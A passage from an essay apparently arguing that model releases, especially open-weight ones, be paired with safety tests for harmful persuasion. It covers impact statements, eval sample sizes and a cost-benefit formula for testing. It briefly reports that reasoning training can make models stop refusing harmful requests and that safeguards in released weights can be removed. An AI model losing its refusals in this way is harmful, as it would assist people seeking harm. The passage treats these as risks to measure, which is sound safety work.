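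Neither answer commits anyone to a test. A paper can satisfy the checklist by naming a danger and recommending that somebody else evaluate it.

NeurIPS required a written impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with the checklist a year later. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of these statements by the consequences and remedies they described. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of the 2020 papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. Both studies examined what authors wrote, so they cannot show whether anyone went on to test a model.

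No study seems to have checked this. One could take papers that mention misuse and release a trained model, and see whether the paper, or the model's documentation within the following year, reports a safety test. Comparing them with similar papers that answered NA would show whether writing the statement is associated with more testing. It would not prove that the statement caused the testing, since researchers who worry about misuse are more likely both to mention it and to test for it.

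### The case for testing early

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model is willing to argue for harmful things, takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model. A research team could run it on a model before and after reasoning training and publish both results. Detecting a rise in harmful persuasion from 30 to 50 per cent of statements would take about 90 statements per model, by the sample-size formula used above for Google's release test. The eval has 100 clearly harmful statements, just enough to detect a rise of that size. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent would take about 350, so the eval in its current form can reliably detect only large changes.

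The timing of safety evaluation matters most for open-weight models, because the developer's last chance to act on a bad result is before release. Once other people have downloaded the parameters, nobody can recall the copies, and Google DeepMind notes that users may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model if it finds a problem later.

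Google still allows itself to openly release a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. One benefit is that outsiders can retrain open-weight models and examine their internal activity, which has produced much of what researchers know about how reasoning training affects refusals.

### Objections and replies

Critics of pairing can point out that a model's persuasiveness depends more on its instructions and on training aimed at persuasion than on general reasoning. For example, the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used made a small model much more persuasive without improving its reasoning. A rule that calls for tests after reasoning training could therefore miss the developers whose models most need testing.

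This is a good reason to widen the trigger to all post-training and to test with the most effective known instructions. It is a weaker reason to exempt reasoning training, which Yong and Bach found can also make models stop refusing harmful requests. Testing whether a model complies with such requests before and after training would catch that change even if the model had become no more persuasive.

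General ability is also an unreliable trigger for safety evaluation. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Yet GPT-4.1 was about as persuasive as Grok 4 when Chen, Kalla and Le tested them that August. The Fortune article also reported that Google planned to publish a fuller safety report only once per model family, and that a critic worried fine-tuned versions might then go unreported.

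The added risk may also be too small to justify a safety evaluation. Persuasion by language models has had little visible effect outside the laboratory, and anyone can already download a capable open-weight model. This objection is mostly right for a small model trained on mathematics, because a propagandist has little reason to choose it over a larger model that is also free. The objection is weaker when the new model would be the best one available for download, or when the training makes a model much cheaper to run. Researchers can check whether a model would be the best available by comparing it with existing open-weight models.

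The cost of evaluation could also stop a university team from publishing, though a large company would hardly notice it. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two versions of a model takes about 1,570 people per version. If each participant costs £2.50, the total for both versions is £7,850, and the study also needs weeks of preparation and ethical review.

Whether a test is worth its cost depends on more than the price. It pays for itself if

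$$p\times a\times H>C$$

where p is the chance that releasing the model would cause additional harm, a is the chance that the test reveals this and someone acts on it, H is the value of the harm avoided, and C is the cost of the test. Suppose that p is 1 per cent and a is 50 per cent. The study with human participants is then worthwhile only if the harm avoided exceeds £1.57 million. An automated test costing £20 pays for itself at £4,000, if it is equally likely to lead to action.

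This favours a tiered rule. Researchers could run an automated test whenever they release a model's trained parameters, and do a study with human participants only if the result changes sharply or the model is among the most capable that anyone can download. Researchers who publish only a method could test the model they trained for their experiments, and leave further testing to whoever applies the method to a larger model.

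The formula also shows why the final step of pairing matters. If nobody is prepared to delay a release, a is zero and no test is worth running, however accurate. A team could avoid this by writing down, before training, which result would make it add safety training or keep the parameters private. NeurIPS could ask for that commitment by adding one line to its checklist.
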